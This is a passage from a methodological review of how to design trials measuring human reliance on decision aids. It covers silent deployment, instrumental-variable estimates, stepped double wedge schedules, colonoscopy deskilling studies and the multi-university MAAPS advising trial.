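One alternative is to record the person's own answer, then show the advice and record the final answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review did this at least some of the time. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people change their first answer to the aid's. For numerical answers, the weight of advice is the fraction of the gap between their first answer and the aid's that they close. If a doctor first estimates a risk at 20%, the aid says 60% and she settles on 30%, she has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight of advice is 0.25.

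Neither measure takes account of whether the aid was right. Suppose a doctor's first judgement differs from the aid's advice in 100 cases, and the aid is right in 60 of them. If she switches in exactly those 60, her switch fraction is 60%. It is also 60% if she switches in a random 60 cases, 24 of which would on average be mistakes. Raees and Papangelis reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four possible results for a yes-or-no decision:

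| First judgement | Advice | Person keeps first judgement | Person switches to advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

A trial should report the two rows separately, because an aid that becomes less accurate will give wrong advice in more cases where the first judgement was right, and right advice in fewer cases where it was wrong. Cases where the first judgement already matches the advice do not show whether the person relied on it. An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in about half of the experiments, counts every final decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had already made the same mistake.

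Asking for a first judgement changes the intervention being tested. A doctor who has to commit to an answer may think harder about the case, or defend her answer once the advice appears. Raees and Papangelis list prompts that make people think before accepting advice among the few measures that improved reliance. If the hospital will not require a first judgement after rollout, the trial may therefore make reliance look better than it will be. Doctors may also give careless first answers if they know advice is coming. One compromise is to ask for a first judgement in a small random share of cases and check whether final decisions in those cases differ from the rest.

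### Storing the recommendation in the control group

Researchers can measure reliance without interrupting anyone by running the aid on every case and hiding its output in the control group. Wang and Baiocchi call this silent deployment. The Dane County bail trial did this, so researchers could estimate how often the judge deferred to the score. The aid has to run at the same point in the process and with the same data in both groups, or the two sets of recommendations will not be comparable.

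Wang and Baiocchi sort decisions into four classes:

| Class | If the recommendation is hidden | If it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Matches | Matches |
| Never aligned | Differs | Differs |
| Yielding | Differs | Matches |
| Contrarian | Matches | Differs |

Nobody can observe the class of a single decision, but randomisation makes the mix of classes the same in both groups, apart from chance. Agreement with a visible recommendation is the always-aligned share plus the yielding share. Agreement with a hidden one is the always-aligned share plus the contrarian share. Subtracting gives

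rise in agreement = yielding share − contrarian share.

If there are no contrarian decisions, the rise in agreement equals the share of decisions that are yielding. Under that assumption, 65% of decisions at Hospital B are always aligned, 20% are yielding and 15% are never aligned.

The aid does not change always-aligned or never-aligned decisions. If it can affect patients only by changing the decision, the whole difference in outcomes comes from yielding decisions and equals their share multiplied by the average effect among them. Therefore

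effect among yielding decisions = difference in average outcome / difference in agreement.

Suppose doctors at Hospital B make the right decision for 81% of patients when they see the recommendation and 71% when they do not. Dividing this 10-point difference by the 20% of decisions that yield to the recommendation gives an effect of 50 percentage points among those decisions. Three-quarters of the changes correct a mistake and one-quarter cause one.

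Economists use the same formula, which they call instrumental variables, when some people in a trial do not take the treatment they are offered. It depends on several assumptions besides random assignment.

The aid must affect outcomes only through the recorded decision. Otherwise, the formula can overstate the decision's effect, as the kidney-alert trial shows. Among patients taking acid-suppressing drugs, alerts led doctors to stop the drug in 5 percentage points more patients, and bad outcomes fell by 4 points. Dividing 4 by 5 would imply that stopping the drug prevented a bad outcome in 80% of the patients whose doctors stopped it because of the alert. This is hard to believe because only 31% of patients without alerts had a bad outcome. Chance could explain some of the result, but the formula also counts the effects of everything else doctors did after reading the alert as effects of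 stopping the drug.

The formula also requires that there be no contrarian decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, make a similar assumption, that a recommendation can move people only towards the recommended action. This can fail if a doctor distrusts the aid so much that its support makes her doubt her own view. If 23% of Hospital B's decisions were yielding and 3% contrarian, agreement would still rise by 20 points, but the formula would mix the effects of the two. The child-protection trial gives reason to doubt the assumption, because a score that redirects attention can move decisions either way.

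The formula requires some yielding decisions, and in practice a fair number of them. In Dane County, agreement rose by 5.6 percentage points and new crime fell by 0.7 points, so the formula gives a fall of about 12 points among yielding decisions. But chance could move the difference in new crime by about 4 points either way, and dividing by 0.056 widens that margin to more than 70 points, which makes the estimate useless.

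Finally, a decision's class can depend on how often the person has seen the aid. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define one version of the effect for people who have always had the aid and another for people seeing it for the first time, each compared with people who have never had it. If reliance changes with exposure, a trial that randomises individual cases estimates neither version.

### Separating right from wrong recommendations

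The same data can show which recommendations doctors yield to. Wang and Baiocchi's method starts with all cases, then removes those where doctors disagree with a visible recommendation (never aligned) and those where they agree with a hidden one (always aligned). What remains describes the yielding decisions. The method works for any characteristic that the aid's visibility cannot change, such as a patient's age. It also works for whether the recommendation was right, if researchers can establish that for every case. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 recommendations at Hospital B are right:

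| Per 1,000 patients | Right recommendations (800) | Wrong recommendations (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Matches when visible | 730 | 120 |
| Matches when hidden | 580 | 70 |
| Yielding decisions | 150 | 50 |
| Disagreements when hidden | 220 | 130 |
| Share of disagreements that yield | 68% | 38% |

Doctors yield to right recommendations more readily than to wrong ones, so they are using the aid with some judgement. The older method of counting over-reliance would include all 120 matches with wrong recommendations, although doctors would have made 70 of those mistakes without the aid. If a new version of the software produced more wrong recommendations, the 38% would be a better starting point for a forecast than the overall 57%.

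Knowing when people follow an aid's advice can also help improve the aid. In an online hiring task, McLaughlin and Spiess got the best results from recommendations designed for people who follow advice only when they are unsure. People given those recommendations did better than either people or the best algorithm working alone.

### Randomising which prediction people see

Some organisations will not withhold an aid from anyone. Researchers can still vary which prediction people see, but they cannot ethically give an applicant or patient a score they know is worse. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this problem by using two models of similar accuracy that often disagreed about individuals.

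The researchers ran the experiment at a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Two models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on the previous year's decisions and the other on decisions from the previous two years. On held-out applications from the previous year, their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.88, respectively. Admissions officers saw each prediction as a score from 1 to 10, which could help them decide what to read first but did not admit or reject anyone automatically. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to display, and officers did not know which model it came from.

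The two models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants (73.2%). Among them, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the admission rate from about 4.0% to 4.4%. The difference of 0.42 percentage points had a standard error of 0.33, so chance could explain it (p = 0.21). Larger gaps between the scores did not have consistently larger effects. When the second model gave the higher score, showing it raised the admission rate by 3.7 percentage points for a gap of four but lowered it by 4.7 points for a gap of five.

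Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But an increase of one percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter, because so few applicants are admitted. About 45% of the disagreements were by a single point on the scale, which an officer might reasonably ignore.

The result could mean that officers gave the score little weight, or that they used it but disregarded modest differences. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, which they take as evidence that the scores mattered. But the models were trained to predict the university's own decisions, so admission rates would have risen with the score even if nobody had looked at it. Records of when officers read each application, and for how long, might have helped, since the score was meant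 to guide their attention.

For this university, the experiment suggests that replacing one model with another of similar accuracy would change few admissions. It provides little evidence about right and wrong outputs, because there is no agreed correct decision for an applicant. It also did not test a rise in errors, since the two models were about equally accurate and gave the same average score.

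### Using accidental errors

Deliberately giving staff wrong risk scores for children in a trial would be unethical, but a software fault once did so by accident. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help child-welfare hotline staff decide which calls to investigate. It displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scores 18 or more, the tool also displays a flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some inputs, which made some of the displayed scores wrong, though most were still close to the correct score.

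In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores for 11,802 calls and compared cases where staff had seen similar scores. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those flagged by mistake. Staff were therefore using other information, not just the displayed score.

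To measure reliance, researchers need to compare cases that have the same correct score but different displayed scores. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova made this comparison in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a longer paper with the same main title, and adjusted for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. If staff relied on the displayed scores, they should have investigated cases with scores that were too low less often than correctly scored cases. Instead, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the score was too low.

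A low score is unlikely to have made staff more worried. The fault did not affect cases at random, and those it affected seem to have been riskier than their correct scores suggested. Among investigated cases, those with scores that were too low had about 2.8 times the odds of leading to services or a reopened case. This extra risk could hide some reliance on the display, so the study rules out blind obedience but does not show how strongly the display influenced staff.

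Staff were more likely to investigate cases with mistaken flags than similar cases without a flag, with odds about 2.4 times as high, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services. There were only 41 such cases, and the difference (p = 0.02) missed the researchers' strict cut-off of 0.01. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, because staff can override mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still be swayed by them. The need for a supervisor's approval may have made staff less likely to override a mistaken flag than a mistaken score.

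Staff responded to the tool when it was right. After its introduction, the share of calls investigated rose from 65% to 77% among calls whose correct score warranted a flag, and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. Other changes could have contributed to these before-and-after differences, but rates had been stable before the launch.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff could still look up the correct records and had learned to make these decisions without a score. Workers hired later might be less able to spot errors. Neither the county nor the researchers could reproduce the fault, so they could not determine what the faulty tool would have shown for calls before its launch.

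### What to log for each case

A trial should keep at least the following for every case, including those in the control group:

- the case, the decision-maker, the site, and the date and time, from which researchers can also reconstruct how often each person had already seen the aid
- whether the case was assigned to have the aid's output visible or hidden, and whether the decision-maker actually opened it
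- the aid's inputs, score and recommendation at the time of the decision, with the threshold and model version
- exactly what appeared on the screen, stored separately from what the aid calculated, with a way to tell a hidden alert from no alert
- the first judgement, if the trial asks for one, and when the person gave it
- the final decision and its time, any approval needed to override the aid, and other important actions taken after the output appeared
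- the outcome, how and when staff established it, and whether the decision itself could have changed it or prevented anyone from observing it

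## Scheduling the trial to show how reliance changes with use

A doctor may respond differently to an aid's first alert than to its five-hundredth. Logging every decision can show this change, but it can't separate the effect of using the aid from the effects of everything else that changed over the same months. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that can separate them by giving different decision-makers the aid for different lengths of time.

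### Four effects instead of one

Take one month of a trial and write *Y*(past, now) for the share of decisions that are right in that month. "Past" is "on" if the doctors saw the aid on every earlier case and "off" if they saw it on none. "Now" is "on" if they see it this month. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects:

- **Global effect** = *Y*(on, on) − *Y*(off, off). This is the full-deployment effect.
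- **Immediate effect** = *Y*(off, on) − *Y*(off, off). This is what happens when people get the aid for the first time.
- **Habituation effect** = *Y*(on, on) − *Y*(off, on). This is the difference that long use makes to people who have the aid now.
- **Skilling effect** = *Y*(on, off) − *Y*(off, off). This is how people perform when they lose the aid after long use, compared with people who never had it.

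Suppose the shares of right decisions in month 12 are:

| | No aid now | Aid now |
|---|---|---|
| Never had the aid before | 70% | 80% |
| Always had the aid before | 67% | 76% |

The immediate effect is +10 percentage points and the habituation effect is −4. They always add up to the global effect, here +6, because *Y*(off, on) cancels in the sum. The skilling effect is −3 points, so these doctors became slightly worse at working alone. A hospital that looked only at its experienced users would compare 76% with 67% and credit the aid with 9 points, 3 more than the hospital gains from having it.

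The same definitions help explain why an aid's effect changes over time. Nobody has habituated in the first month, so

change in global effect = change in immediate effect + habituation effect.

If the global effect was 12 points in month 1 and 6 points in month 12, and the immediate effect fell from 12 to 10, then habituation accounts for 4 of the 6 lost points. The other 2 come from changes that would also affect a new user, such as a different mix of patients or a shortage of beds. If a new mix of patients raises the false-positive rate during the trial, the worse advice lowers the immediate effect, because even doctors using the aid for the first time receive it. Any loss of trust among doctors who have already seen the extra false alarms appears in the habituation effect.

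### When the first effect and the later one have opposite signs

If the immediate effect is negative and the habituation effect positive, the aid makes decisions worse at first, but people learn to use it. It may or may not be beneficial by the end of the trial. A short trial could therefore lead a hospital to reject the aid too early. Wang and Baiocchi suggest letting people practise on realistic cases before using the aid on real ones, or redesigning the screen so that it is easier to learn.

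If the immediate effect is positive and the habituation effect negative, the early benefit shrinks and may turn into harm. People may have come to follow the aid uncritically or started ignoring it. These problems need different remedies, and the two effects alone cannot show which has occurred. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Logged recommendations would also help, since agreement with the aid should rise if people are following it uncritically and fall if they are ignoring it.

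A habituation effect can also appear when people follow the aid as often as before. If they learn which recommendations to trust, they choose better when to follow it, and their decisions improve.

### The stepped double wedge

Hospitals already run stepped wedge trials, in which groups switch from the old practice to the new one at staggered times. Wang and Baiocchi add a second set of groups, which start with the aid and lose it at staggered times. They call the result a stepped double wedge. With four periods, the smallest version needs eight doctors:

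| Doctor | Schedule | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always aided | on | on | on | on |
| B | Never aided | off | off | off | off |
| C | Starts in period 2 | off | on | on | on |
| D | Starts in period 3 | off | off | on | on |
| E | Starts in period 4 | off | off | off | on |
| F | Stops in period 2 | on | off | off | off |
| G | Stops in period 3 | on | on | off | off |
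| H | Stops in period 4 | on | on | on | off |

In period 3, doctors A and H have had the aid throughout, while B and E have never had it. D has just received it and G has just lost it. Researchers can therefore estimate every effect from people working in the same period:

| Effect in period 3 | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | A and H with B and E |
| Immediate | D with B and E |
| Habituation | A and H with D |
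| Skilling | G with B and E |

Doctors C and F do not contribute to any of these estimates in period 3, because each has worked both with and without the aid. The number of doctors who contribute to the estimate of the global effect falls from eight in period 1 to six, four and two in the later periods. If a hospital wants only the global effect, it will get a more precise estimate by giving each doctor the aid either always or never.

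A real trial would put several people on each schedule. Wang and Baiocchi derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case total squared error of the four estimates. For 100 doctors and four periods, their formula gives about 18 never-aided and 15 always-aided doctors, 12 to 15 on each starting schedule and 9 to 11 on each stopping schedule. The never-aided group is the largest because it is the comparison for three of the four effects. With these proportions, a trial needs at least 12 doctors to have someone on every schedule.

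Their mathematics treats each period as a single decision, but a hospital would more likely use periods of weeks or months. If doctors lose patience with false alarms within two weeks, an "immediate" effect measured over one month already includes much of the habituation. The estimates also assume that people do not react to a change before it happens, but a doctor who knows she will lose the aid next month might start practising without it.

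### Colonoscopy and the skilling effect

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the centres then had the software on or off depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer was:

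| | Software off | Software on |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction | 28.4% (226 of 795) | – |
| After the introduction | 22.4% (145 of 648) | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners who had never learned to work alone cannot explain the drop.

The table also shows how a comparison group can mislead. After the software was introduced, detection was about 3 points higher with it on than with it off, but still about 3 points lower than before the introduction. Chance could explain either difference. But if the fall in unaided detection is real and the software caused it, a trial that compared only the later colonoscopies would report a benefit where there was none. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised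 trials of such software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors doing the unaided colonoscopies in each trial had used the software.

The study is observational and had no group of doctors who went without the software throughout, so other changes could have caused the fall. The most worrying is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may examine the bowel more quickly, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the examinations took. The patients also changed. More of them were men, which should have raised detection, but Zhou thinks other differences probably remain after statistical adjustment. The centres with the highest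 detection rates at the start had the largest falls, as would happen if their early figures had been high by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in this study alone. A later one points the other way. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

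| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after losing the software than before getting it. But the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the group kept gaining experience for about two years, which could hide a loss of skill.

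Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss might therefore fade once the software is gone. If so, it would affect the comparison group in a trial that alternates between aided and unaided cases more than a hospital that gave up the software.

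A stepped double wedge would handle most of these problems. A change in waiting lists would affect, in the same month, both the doctors who had never used the software and those who had just lost it, so its effect would largely cancel out when the two groups were compared. Trials of trainees could use the same schedule. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combined five trials with 3,158 patients, calls trainees' later performance without the software the priority question for research.

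### How far a case-level trial misses in the long run

Wang and Baiocchi also calculated how wrong the results of a trial that randomises individual cases would be if people's behaviour changed in one of three ways. Their models resemble those of Raji and Liu but measure whether decisions are right, not just whether they change. All three models assume that the skilling effect is zero.

As in Raji and Liu's formulas, *e* is exposure and θ is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The carry-over, *k*, measures how strongly past experience changes present agreement with the aid. The bias is the trial's estimate minus the global effect, after many decisions. The last column uses *e* = ½, θ = 0.25 (an aid that is right 75% of the time) and *k* = 0.2.

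| Behaviour | What changes with use | Long-run bias | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People agree more with every recommendation | −(1 − *e*)(1 − 2θ)*k* | −5 points |
| Alert fatigue | People agree less after seeing errors | +(1 − *e*)(1 − 2θ)θ*k* | +1.25 points |
| Calibrated reliance | People agree more when the aid is right and less when it is wrong | −(1 − *e*)*k* | −10 points |

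Under automation bias, a person who always has the aid eventually agrees with it 20 percentage points more often than a first-time user. A person who has it for half of cases shows only half that increase, so the trial misses 10 points of agreement. Of every 10 extra decisions that match the aid, on average 7.5 become right and 2.5 become wrong, a net gain of 5, so the trial underestimates the aid's benefit by 5 points.

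Under alert fatigue, people with full exposure see more errors and agree with the aid less. The trial misses a 2.5-point drop in agreement, which would have lowered the share of correct decisions by 1.25 points, so it overestimates the aid's benefit. Under calibrated reliance, the trial again misses a 10-point change, but all of that change is improvement, so it underestimates the benefit by the full 10 points, however accurate the aid is.

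The bias from alert fatigue is largest when the aid is right 75% of the time, because fatigue does harm only when errors make people tire of the aid and they then ignore advice worth following. The formula multiplies the error rate θ by the value of following the advice, 1 − 2θ. In the example, the bias is 0.8 points for an aid that is right 90% of the time, 1.25 points at 75%, 0.8 points at 60% and zero at 50%.

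The figure for alert fatigue is small partly because its model multiplies *k* by the error rate. A *k* of 0.2 therefore changes long-run agreement by only 5 points here, compared with 20 points in the other two models. If fatigue also reduced agreement by 20 points, the bias would be +5 points, the same size as in the automation bias model but with the opposite sign.

Despite its name, the alert-fatigue model treats misses the same as false alarms. If a lower threshold replaced ten misses with ten false alarms, the model would predict no change in reliance. But in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, false alarms did more harm than the same number of misses. The model is therefore a poor guide to how reliance changes when only the false-positive rate rises. It also requires people to learn of each error before their next decision.

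The signs of the results also depend on the assumption, in the first two models, that whether a person agrees with the aid is unrelated to whether the aid is right. Under this assumption, a person working alone can never be more accurate than an aid that is right more than half the time, so growing automation bias improves decisions in the model. But a doctor who has information the software lacks may disagree mainly when it is wrong. If she stopped disagreeing, her decisions would get worse, and the trial would overestimate the benefit of full deployment.

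A trial's average result can also be further from the eventual effect than the long-run formulas imply, because it includes early cases decided before people have adapted. Suppose each person makes 28 decisions and each new case counts for 10% of their running impression of the aid. In the automation-bias example, the trial's average would be about 6 points below the global effect at the end of the trial, compared with 5 points in the long run. Researchers who randomise cases should at least report early and late results separately.

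### How many decision-makers it takes

The stepped double wedge removes these biases but produces noisier estimates, like any design that randomises decision-makers, and it uses only some of them in each comparison. Wang and Baiocchi simulated both designs to find out when the new one has the smaller typical total error for the global effect, counting both bias and chance. The table gives the approximate number of decision-makers it needs:

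| Carry-over | Automation bias | Alert fatigue | Calibrated reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3,678 | not reached | 1,247 |
| 0.1 | 833 | not reached | 260 |
| 0.2 | 175 | 5,827 | better at every size simulated |

"Not reached" means the case-level trial had the smaller error at every simulated size. The exact numbers depend on the simulation's settings. The new design does worse when decision-makers differ more from one another, and better when each makes many decisions and the carry-over is strong.

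Few organisations have 833 doctors or judges to assign. If a hospital has 40 doctors and wants only the global effect, a case-level trial will often give a more accurate estimate than the double wedge despite its bias, especially if the main worry is modest alert fatigue. The case for the double wedge is stronger when the hospital needs to know how the effect develops, because a case-level trial cannot separate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects unless researchers assume a particular formula for how behaviour changes.

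Colleagues also influence each other. A doctor tired of the alerts may complain about them to one who is about to receive them, which would reduce the immediate effect. Doctors with the aid may order more tests or send more patients to intensive care, leaving fewer beds for their colleagues' patients. Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole groups or sites to schedules when such influence is likely. But a hospital network with 400 doctors at 10 sites then has only 10 units to randomise, fewer than the 12 that Wang and Baiocchi's group sizes require for four periods.

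A hospital can randomise patients using something as simple as odd and even record numbers. For a double wedge, its software has to store a schedule for each doctor, track the doctor's place in it and switch the display accordingly. The analysis also has to allow for patients who see several doctors on different schedules, or the same doctor several times.

### What trials have done so far

Wang and Baiocchi's review covers 274 trials from 246 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Every trial showed the aid to at least one person more than once, but only 51 (19%) examined whether its effect changed with repeated use or persisted after people lost the aid. Researchers randomised decision-makers in 189 trials, individual decisions in 52 and groups of decision-makers in 11. Two trials used a stepped-wedge design. Three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases.

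The median trial had 89 decision-makers, who made 28 decisions each. A person who sees an aid on half of 28 cases gets 14 recommendations, of which three or four are wrong if the aid is right 75% of the time. That is little experience for forming a settled view of the aid, and a radiologist in routine practice could see 14 outputs in a day.

The review was done quickly. An AI research tool called Elicit searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and Wang alone checked the extracted data. She removed 43 of the 289 papers that Elicit had accepted and corrected its entry for trial design 95 times. She also made 36 corrections to its entries on whether a trial had examined repeated use, changing 22 of them from "no" to "yes". Nobody checked the papers that Elicit had rejected, so the review may have missed relevant trials. The 274 studies also include 21 that compared people before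 and after they saw the aid, without randomising anything. The 51 studies that examined repeated use are therefore best treated as roughly a fifth of the total, though even a sizeable error would leave them in a minority.

### Randomising the threshold as well

These designs all keep the aid fixed, so they cannot show what would happen if its false-positive rate rose. A hospital can test that by randomising the aid's threshold as well as exposure to the aid.

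For the invented kidney clinic, crossing two thresholds with two levels of exposure gives four groups, to which the clinic would add doctors who never see the alerts:

| Group | Alerts per 1,000 patients | False alarms | Correct-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial threshold, half of patients | 58 | 23 | 61% |
| Trial threshold, every patient | 115 | 45 | 61% |
| Lower threshold, half of patients | 135 | 90 | 33% |
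| Lower threshold, every patient | 270 | 180 | 33% |

The two middle groups get a similar number of alerts, but a much smaller share of them is correct in the group with the lower threshold. If doctors in that group comply less, the likely reason is the quality of the alerts. The two groups with the lower threshold get alerts of equal quality, but one gets twice as many. If the doctors who get more alerts comply less, the reason is volume. A trial with a single threshold can vary only the volume.

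Overall compliance would still be a misleading measure, because the lower threshold adds weaker alerts that a sensible doctor would act on less often. The clinic should compare patients with similar scores instead. Among doctors who have alerts switched on for every patient, the scores fall into three bands:

| Score | Trial threshold | Lower threshold | Patients per 1,000 | With an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
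| Above both thresholds | alert | alert | 115 | 70 |
| Between the thresholds | silence | alert | 155 | 20 |
| Below both thresholds | silence | silence | 730 | 10 |

Patients in the top band trigger the same alert in both groups, and randomisation makes them similar apart from chance. Provided the alerts look identical in both groups, comparing how often doctors act on them tests whether extra false alarms reduce reliance. If doctors with the lower threshold act on fewer of these alerts, it is because of their experience with the extra ones. The bottom band tests reliance on the absence of an alert in the same way, and the middle band shows what the extra alerts achieve.

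Each doctor needs to stay on one threshold for a long time. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a trial that also crossed two features, but it chose again among the four combinations after every practice session by a psychotherapy student. This measures a feature's immediate effect efficiently. But if a clinic chose the threshold again for every patient, all its doctors would see the same mixture of good and bad alerts, and nothing would cause their reliance to diverge.

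Such a trial can be a practical size. If 20 doctors use each threshold and each sees 200 patients, with alerts on for every patient, each doctor would get about 23 alerts in the top band. If differences between doctors account for 5% of the variation in compliance, the difference in compliance between the two groups would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The trial would almost certainly detect a fall in compliance from 80% to 62%, the point at which the clinic's lower threshold stops helping more patients. It would probably miss a fall of 5 points.

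Lowering the threshold also reduces misses, so the test does not completely isolate the effect of false alarms. Researchers could do that only by adding fake alerts, which would be unethical with real patients. Both thresholds should be ones the hospital would be willing to use. The trial must also last long enough for doctors to discover which alerts were wrong. A doctor seeing 200 patients would get 36 false alarms at the lower threshold, compared with 9 at the trial threshold, but she may not recognise most of them until weeks later.

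## Checking sites, staff and workload before expanding

A trial that varies the threshold and exposure shows how one group of decision-makers responds to an aid. An organisation that wants to expand the aid to other sites also needs to know whether staff there will have the time and working arrangements to respond in the same way. A US trial of college advising ran the same programme at 11 universities, and only one had significant gains.

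### One programme at eleven universities

The trial, called Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), began in autumn 2016 at 11 large public universities. Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis (2023) report its six-year results in *MAAPS Advising Experiment*. The students came from low-income families or were the first in their family to attend college. All of them got ordinary advising, and a randomly chosen half also got MAAPS advising. MAAPS advisers regularly reviewed each student's degree plan, used software alerts about students who might be in trouble, and contacted students without waiting to be asked. Most advisers started with 150 students or fewer.

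Ten universities ended the programme after three years, but Georgia State University, which led the project, continued for longer. Rossman and colleagues write in one place that it continued for all six years and in another that it stopped in spring 2020, after four. The evaluation included 964 of the 1,037 students in Georgia State's records, leaving out those who proved ineligible, opted out or died.

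| | Ordinary advising | MAAPS advising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All 11 universities** | | | |
| Graduated within six years | 70% | 70% | 0 points (p = 0.69) |
| Graduated or still enrolled after six years | 77% | 76% | −1 point (p = 0.11) |
| **Georgia State** | | | |
| Grade point average after four years | 2.94 | 3.10 | +0.16 (p = 0.001) |
| Credits earned after four years | 85.5 | 91.1 | +5.6 (p = 0.03) |
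| Graduated within six years | 61% | 68% | +7 points (p = 0.02) |
| **UC Riverside** | | | |
| Graduated or still enrolled after six years | 85% | 80% | −5 points (p = 0.06) |

The pooled analysis of 10,037 students is large enough to rule out an average rise in graduation of more than about 2 percentage points. The four-year figures come from an earlier evaluation, Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, which also reports that Oregon State and Purdue had significant or nearly significant gains after two and a half years, but these had faded by the end of the fourth year. If the trial had ended at two and a half years, it might have been reported as a success at three sites.

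The six-year gain at Georgia State should also be treated with some caution. Rossman and colleagues tested two outcomes at each of the 11 universities and counted any p-value below 0.10 as significant. Even if the programme had no effect anywhere, 22 tests would produce about two significant results on average. They found two, the rise in graduation at Georgia State and the fall at UC Riverside. The Riverside result depends on very few students: 38 in the ordinary group were still enrolled without a degree, compared with 20 in the MAAPS group. Georgia State's gain is harder to dismiss because grades rose too, and the improvement had already appeared in the first year. But the true rise in graduation there could plausibly be from 1 to 13 points.

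Almost all of that rise was among Black students, 70% of whom graduated with MAAPS advising and 55% without. Across all 11 universities, however, Black students' graduation rate rose by only 3 points, a difference that chance could explain. About a third of these students were at Georgia State, so Black students elsewhere cannot have gained much on average. Reweighting Georgia State's results to match another university's mix of students would therefore have given a misleading forecast.

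### Why Georgia State may have differed

Caseloads are one possible reason. Schechtman and colleagues note that Georgia State had cut its ratio from 700 students per adviser to 300, and that MAAPS advisers had about 150. The trial there probably compared advisers with 150 students to advisers with 300. According to the University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising*, the three universities with early significant gains all kept caseloads at 150. Six universities had lost advisers or other staff by the end of the second year, which pushed caseloads far above that level. But Georgia State had turnover too, with five people filling three MAAPS posts during the trial, so turnover alone does not rule out success.

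Georgia State also had a central advising office, and its MAAPS advisers were their students' only advisers. At eight universities, students kept an adviser in their department and saw the MAAPS adviser as an extra. Many preferred the adviser they already had. At four universities, between a third and a half of the students assigned to MAAPS advisers had not met them in person by the end of the second year. One other university used MAAPS advisers as students' only advisers and had no significant gains, but it had only two of the three planned advisers for most of the project, and its alert system was late.

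Alert systems also differed between universities. A few had none for the first half of the programme. At others, advisers had to search for alerts or combine information from several systems. Georgia State's advisers contacted students no more often than advisers elsewhere, but Rossman and colleagues think its better alert tools and student support distinguished it from the other universities.

All these explanations came after the results, and with only one success among 11 universities, almost anything unusual about Georgia State could seem to explain its success. The programme was also modelled partly on Georgia State's own earlier reforms, so its staff already worked in much the way MAAPS required. The other ten universities were a better test of what happens when an organisation adopts a programme designed elsewhere.

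### What the advisers knew

Advisers may also have succeeded because they had information about students that the software lacked. Schechtman and colleagues looked for signs of this in 3,507 meetings with 424 Georgia State students. After each meeting, advisers recorded which of 20 kinds of intervention they had made, such as correcting a student's course schedule.

The researchers paired students who had nearly identical university enrolment data. If advisers acted only on those data and their actions had no effect, a student who received an intervention would be no more or less likely to do better later than the other student in the pair. The researchers repeatedly swapped the interventions within pairs at random, then checked whether interventions predicted outcomes better in the real records than in the shuffled ones.

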